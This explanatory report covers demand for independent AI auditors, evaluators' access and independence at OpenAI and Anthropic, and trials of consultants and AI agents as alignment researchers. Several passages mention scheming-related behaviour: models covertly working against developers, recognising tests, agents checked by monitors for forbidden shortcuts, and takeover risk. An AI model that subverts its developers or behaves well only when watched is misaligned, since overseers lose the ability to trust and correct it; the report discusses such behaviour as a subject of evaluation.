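Demand for auditors rose abruptly in September 2026. Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with employee-like access. Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The document is voluntary and creates no regulation.

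In September, California passed one law that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that test whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. Annual audits are due to begin in Illinois in 2028. The federal FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, also provides for independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom developed the idea, told CNBC that the government should license these organisations, because evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers.

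A registry helps companies find auditors but does not train any. The number of auditors the country needs depends above all on how thorough the audits are. If each of the six companies that signed the White House document had one assessment a year, done by six people over four months, each company would need two person-years of work annually.

| Arrangement at each of six companies | Full-time auditors needed |
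|---|---|
| One assessment a year by six people over four months | 12 |
| Six people there permanently | 36 |
| Six people there permanently for each of the four kinds of risk | 144 |

Existing evaluators could carry out the first arrangement with little new hiring. The second would occupy most of METR's staff. The third would need about three times METR's staff, mostly experienced people, which is about a tenth of the 1,400 people thought to work full-time on AI safety. So there are enough auditors for the brief assessments that companies have begun to buy, but far too few for the audits that Brundage and colleagues want.

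Anthropic has agreed to something close to the second arrangement. In October it gave a six-person team from METR access like an employee's. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with the risk reviews, training records and incident reports that employees produce. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure. His objection applies to an audit of the entire company, but six people could still answer a narrower question well.

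Anthropic is also embedding staff from Faculty, an AI business that the consulting firm Accenture owns, and is paying for their work directly. METR and the other nonprofits in talks with Anthropic planned to use their own money.

### What OpenAI has contracted

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table draws on the terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

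| Evaluator | Work agreed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months testing whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which employees they interview |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed |
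| Transluce | Spends six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027 | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These contracts should produce useful tests, but little of the work amounts to an audit. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments, which Mowshowitz regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. Apollo's work comes closest to an audit because it will judge OpenAI against four stated claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use.

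Goodfire is closer to a contractor, since its findings are meant to help OpenAI improve its models. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such an offer shows that an AI company could buy an evaluator and take its scarce specialists.

In a blog post on the agreements, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises assessors some of the resources its own researchers have, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of a team and has set different terms for each evaluator. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the limits the article describes appear in announcements by OpenAI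 and the evaluators.

### What more staff could not fix

External testers often have to share a single connection to a model, which limits how many requests they can make. Some told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Suppose a full test takes 4,000 runs and the connection allows 400 a day. The test needs ten days, so a tester with only four can complete 40% of it. Doubling the team would not change that, but raising the limit to 1,000 runs a day would let the same team finish. The company could do that by providing some more compute.

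The Hugging Face investigation was limited by both staffing and access. OpenAI first let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit work on site for two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The investigators had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. A larger team could have read more of the material itself, but only OpenAI could decide how many people to admit and for how long.

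The methods are also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to generalise from a test to situations it doesn't cover. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Apollo found this more often in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had assessed before. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, auditors learn little by running the same test more often. Funding research into better methods would help, but that research also needs experienced people.

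### The right to publish

An evaluator that finds something alarming cannot always tell the public. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which confidential evidence could appear in the public version. The companies had no editorial control over the rest, according to METR (2026). The public version of METR's later report on Anthropic leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow its AI-assisted research, so outsiders cannot check that part of the argument.

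Apollo's contract gives it some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Employees' statements are harder to publish. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report that refusal.

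A dispute at OpenAI in October makes this clause more important. The company dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with external evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and feared that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed his account. In a public post that CNBC quotes, it wrote that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

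Both sides could be describing the same events, since an employee who gives an evaluator a document may believe that Altman's promise of access covers it, while the company regards it as confidential. No independent body has established what the three shared or whether it broke OpenAI's rules. All three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident and now say that the November contracts retreat from Altman's promise. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the remaining employees may be more cautious about what they tell Apollo, and adding interviewers would not make them less cautious.

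Investigators with legal powers depend less on a company's goodwill than contracted evaluators do, because a court can order the company to hand over documents. If a company refuses an evaluator's request, the evaluator can only report the refusal. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

### Dependence on the company under audit

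An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on it for free credits and early access. In March 2026 somebody stole a key to one of METR's accounts and used $600,000 worth of AI model credits in three weeks. METR did not have to pay, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR has since hired a head of security and is adding more security staff, which will use some of its new money. The theft also showed how much an AI company can contribute without donating money. If a developer stopped providing free credits and early access, METR's work would be much harder. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

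Evaluators' staff can have conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that some of the people with the right technical skills come from AI companies and still own shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud.

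Anthropic says that funding for external evaluators should eventually come from government or from a pool that several parties pay into. An evaluator could then publish a harsh report without losing its income, though it would still need the company to give it access.

Remedies for staff conflicts of interest are more awkward because they reduce the number of people auditors can hire. Brundage and colleagues want people to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Suppose an auditor finds 25 suitable senior candidates, 15 of whom left AI companies within the past year. A one-year ban on all audit work would leave only 10. If the ban covered only audits of a person's former employer, the auditor could hire from all 25 and assign the 15 to audits of other companies, provided they sold any shares that created a conflict. A former OpenAI researcher could help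 audit Google during that year, or train junior auditors who have never worked for either company.

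## Trials of consultants and AI systems as substitutes for staff

An auditor that keeps former OpenAI staff off its OpenAI audits gives up some of the few people with the right experience, and training others takes years. A donor who wants results sooner might instead hire consultants or pay for AI systems that do research. Researchers have tested both, mostly on tasks that someone else had already defined.

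### Looking for researchers in consulting firms

*How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) tried to count how many employees of IT consulting firms could do technical machine learning research. Coefficient Giving paid for the study. The team collected firms from the business database Crunchbase, author affiliations on research papers, and its own contacts. It kept 403 of the 2,121 organisations it screened because they seemed to offer machine learning consulting. These had about 3.27 million employees, most of them at very large firms such as Accenture and Deloitte.

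The team counted people as researchers if they could build and train a small language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code, and find out why a training run had gone wrong, judging this from their LinkedIn profiles. Two people first labelled 585 profiles by hand, 153 of them as researchers. The team then chose three keyword searches and three AI classifiers that did well on those profiles, and combined their results in a statistical model that allowed for shared errors. On the hand-labelled profiles, the model correctly identified 79% of the researchers and misclassified 7.4% of everyone else as researchers.

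At an error rate of 7.4%, about 240,000 of 3.27 million people would be wrongly classified as researchers. To correct for this, the model starts from an assumed share of researchers, which is 10% at firms with fewer than 100 staff and 0.1% at firms with more than 10,000. A positive classification multiplies the odds that someone is a researcher by about 10.7 (0.79/0.074). This raises the probability from 10% to 54% at the smallest firms but only from 0.1% to 1.1% at the largest, so the count for the largest firms depends heavily on the assumed share.

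The central estimate was 1,121 researchers (80% interval: 252 to 3,165), or about one employee in 2,900. The method found no researchers at 126 of the 403 firms.

The team also tried the method on two comparison groups. They found hardly any researchers at companies such as Patagonia and Coca-Cola, but they had assumed an even lower starting share for those companies. They found only 9 among Anthropic's 2,000 staff, which Schons and colleagues call implausibly low. They had only keyword counts for Anthropic, as they did for several of the largest consultancies, so the method may have missed people at those consultancies too.

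The estimate is too high for a donor's purposes because it includes researchers who are unlikely to be looking for consulting work. Yandex, Cohere, Scale AI, Cerebras and Mistral account for 213 of the 1,121, about a fifth. These companies mainly build their own AI models, chips or other products, and Cohere and Mistral also appear in the comparison group of AI companies.

### What a three-day trial can show

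Schons and colleagues also invited 97 companies, more than half of them from outside their list, to apply for a paid trial. Twenty applied, and eight took part in July and August 2025. Each had three days and the equivalent of two full-time staff to add a new unlearning method to existing research code. Unlearning trains a model to forget something, such as dangerous knowledge. Two machine learning researchers scored the code and the written report.

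| Who did the task | Result |
|---|---|
| Three firms | Recommended, each with a score above 90% |
| Two firms | Conditionally recommended, with 50% to 70% |
| Three firms | Not recommended, with less than 50% |
| AI agents using GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, eight runs each | Not recommended, with 30% to 40% in every run |

Most of the AI agents wrote usable code and a coherent report, but few completed the unlearning. The agents were models from mid-2025, so their scores are weak evidence about later models. No academic or AI company researchers did the task, so it is unknown what a good safety team would have scored. The results of eight firms that chose to apply are also not enough to estimate what share of the 1,121 people would do well.

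Firms that charged for the trial asked $45 to $350 an hour. Over 2,000 hours, that is $90,000 to $700,000, compared with $300,000 a year for a person in the hypothetical research group. Individual firms' results are confidential, so a donor cannot tell whether the more expensive firms did better work. Some small firms said they had little spare capacity, and some large ones wanted a minimum contract size.

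Even very competent firms preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the goal and take responsibility for the direction. In the trial, somebody had already chosen the method, supplied the code and written the scoring guide. Three days are enough to see whether a team writes sound code and asks sensible questions, but not whether it would choose a useful research question or abandon a bad idea after two months. Some employers told MATS Research that even three months can be too short to judge independence.

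The firms that did well could help a senior researcher who has well-defined experiments but too few people to run them. Coefficient Giving planned to fund two-month projects after the trial, which would better test how much direction consultants need.

### AI systems with a score to improve

By 2026 AI agents could do much more. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a trial in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (harmful answers that a user tricks a model into giving). The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells Claude and so has an interest in the result.

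For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. An AI monitor checked its code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and posted the result for the other four to build on.

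The score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. If it made no progress on one of the tests, it would score zero. The evaluators also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

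The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 people for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to describe a method, which the team carried out. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

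Anthropic does not treat the agents' and people's results as directly comparable, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. An agent that made a model worse at mathematics could try something else an hour later, while a person whose idea had the same problem scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the ability check.

The agents also benefited from many attempts, since their result was the best of about 150. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap, and measurement error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 63% by luck alone. For deception, Anthropic reports 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

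In another experiment, the team gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that current agents don't need such hints for this kind of task. But all the runs read the same survey of published work, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique. People had also chosen the ten failures and the tests. The version on Anthropic's research blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized alignment failures" would be more accurate, because the agents had good measures of each failure before they started.

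Chen and colleagues ran one test that was closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the stronger model's safety gap. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The result is impressive for 60 hours, but the comparison covers only the ten failures, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through further training on other tasks.

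### AI systems with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a task with no score to improve in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They drew the task from the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet public. The first question was how to describe and control the personas a language model adopts, and the second was how to detect when new tabular data differs from the data a model was trained on.

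An agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on Claude and additional money for computing. It could not find the original authors' answer online. Those authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, which included repairing faulty cloud machines and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but had dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that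 the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, which one author called "a huge leap".

Both agents could get feedback from AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Each finished with more than half of its Claude budget unspent.

Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A software bug repeatedly made the agents lose part of their working memory, 14 times in one run. But when the team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same weaknesses appeared. The team plans to test Opus 5 and Fable 5, which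 may do better.

Since both studies used Opus 4.8, a weaker model cannot explain the difference. Chen's agents quickly got a score showing whether a method had worked, while the agents in the other study got written criticism and had to decide which parts mattered. The lack of a score fits the mistakes those agents made, but it may not be the whole explanation because the software and the time allowed also differed.

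### What stays scarce when research gets cheaper

AI labour is most useful where experts have more good ideas than time. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes this situation at Anthropic, which has far too few people to pursue all the directions its researchers find exciting. Somebody still has to turn each direction into a task with a measure of success. If a dangerous behaviour is too new or too rare to have a test, agents like Chen's have no score to work towards.

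People who hire in AI safety told MATS Research in late 2025 that automation was raising the standard they expected of staff. They said senior engineers got much more from AI tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and somebody later had to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose research directions and check what AI systems produced. These forecasts come from interviews, but they match the two studies.

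Employers who act on this forecast may worsen the shortage of supervisors. In the earlier example, a group with 40 juniors gained six new supervisors a year. If the group replaced half of its juniors with AI agents and the same share of the rest became ready to supervise, it would gain three.

Checking the agents' work also takes experienced people. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods. An expert would have needed 40 weeks to spend an hour on each, but the tests picked out the few worth examining. Kirgis and colleagues had no such test, and they report that grading a paper properly takes an expert days.

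Review can limit how much cheap output a group can use. Suppose agents produce 100 results a week, each taking six hours at $4 an hour, roughly what Chen and colleagues paid for Claude. One result in 20 is useful. The group uses only results that its senior researchers have checked. They have 50 hours a week for checking, cost $150 an hour, and need five hours per result.

| Change | Results per week | Checked | Useful results found | Cost per useful result |
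|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 0.5 | $19,800 |
| Ten times as many agents | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | $63,000 |
| Twice as many hours for checking | 100 | 20 | 1 | $17,400 |
| A filter that makes one in four checked results useful | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | $3,960 |

Running ten times as many agents would help if a filter could reliably pick out the best results, since the best 10 of 1,000 should be better than the best 10 of 100. Without a filter, the extra agents only add cost. A donor might therefore get more from good tests than from more agents. An AI reviewer could serve as a filter, but nobody has shown that it would work for open-ended research. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected most of the drafts, but both papers were bad, so those reviewers may reject everything.

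The group could also skip the checks and use all 100 results, 95 of which would be useless or wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is dangerous. Many tasks in alignment research require judgements that people make unreliably, so AI systems could repeat the same kind of error across many studies without anyone noticing. A company might then wrongly conclude that its next model was safe, even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone.

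Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in 2024, described the same choice to 80,000 Hours. People can check all of the AI systems' work, which slows it down, or trust the systems and risk giving them the power to take over. She thinks a crucial step is to find safeguards good enough to justify relying on the systems' work.

Access to compute is uneven. A commenter on *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* reports that safety researchers outside AI companies don't feel very short of it, while those inside say they get a lot of value from having huge amounts. The commenter suspects that the outsiders haven't imagined what they could do with more, and adds that they would need the infrastructure to use it. Money may also not buy access to the AI systems that are best at research. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Anthropic's strongest model,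 Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### Spending tens of billions on AI labour

One forum author estimated that safety nonprofits need only about $7 billion until superintelligence. The same author proposes that philanthropists spend much of the remaining money on compute during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They would use it to run AI systems that do safety work and to do experiments and training. The author tentatively thinks that even tens of billions of dollars, in today's money, would be well spent this way.

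The author estimates that spending on compute would do less good than giving more grants to nonprofits, as long as the nonprofits can use the money. Another $1 billion for nonprofits would do as much good as lowering the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. The same amount spent on compute would be equivalent to a reduction of 0.04 points, or perhaps 0.1 if donors first invest the money exceptionally well. But compute could absorb much more money.

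The author calls these numbers very unstable. Few people have studied the idea, and it is uncertain whether donors will be able to turn money into compute or use that compute well. An earlier forum post on the same proposal warned that AI labour could be important and still not offer a good way to spend $10 billion.

At $4 an hour, $10 billion would buy 2.5 billion hours of an agent's work, before the cost of experiments. Even if experts spent only one hour checking every 100 hours of that work, they would need 25 million hours, or 12,500 person-years. That would take all 1,400 people thought to work full-time on AI safety about nine years. The proposal therefore depends on AI systems that can do most of the checking and that people have good reason to trust.

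Donors also disagree about how long to wait before spending. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during the explosion rather than before it. One argument is that AI systems that can replace human workers would end the hiring problems that make organisations hard to expand. That would be true of systems that could succeed at tasks like the two NeurIPS questions, though people would still want to know whether the answers were right.

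Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects, argues for giving more money sooner in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. It reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor give about 5% of the current budget before the end of 2029, and proposes 30% to 50% instead. It expects philanthropic funding to grow faster than investments in AI, partly because many future donors already hold such investments. Money would then be less scarce later, so a dollar given now would matter more.

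The need for review is another reason to spend some of the money early, because it takes time to develop tests that distinguish good safety research from bad and to train people who can judge work that no test covers.
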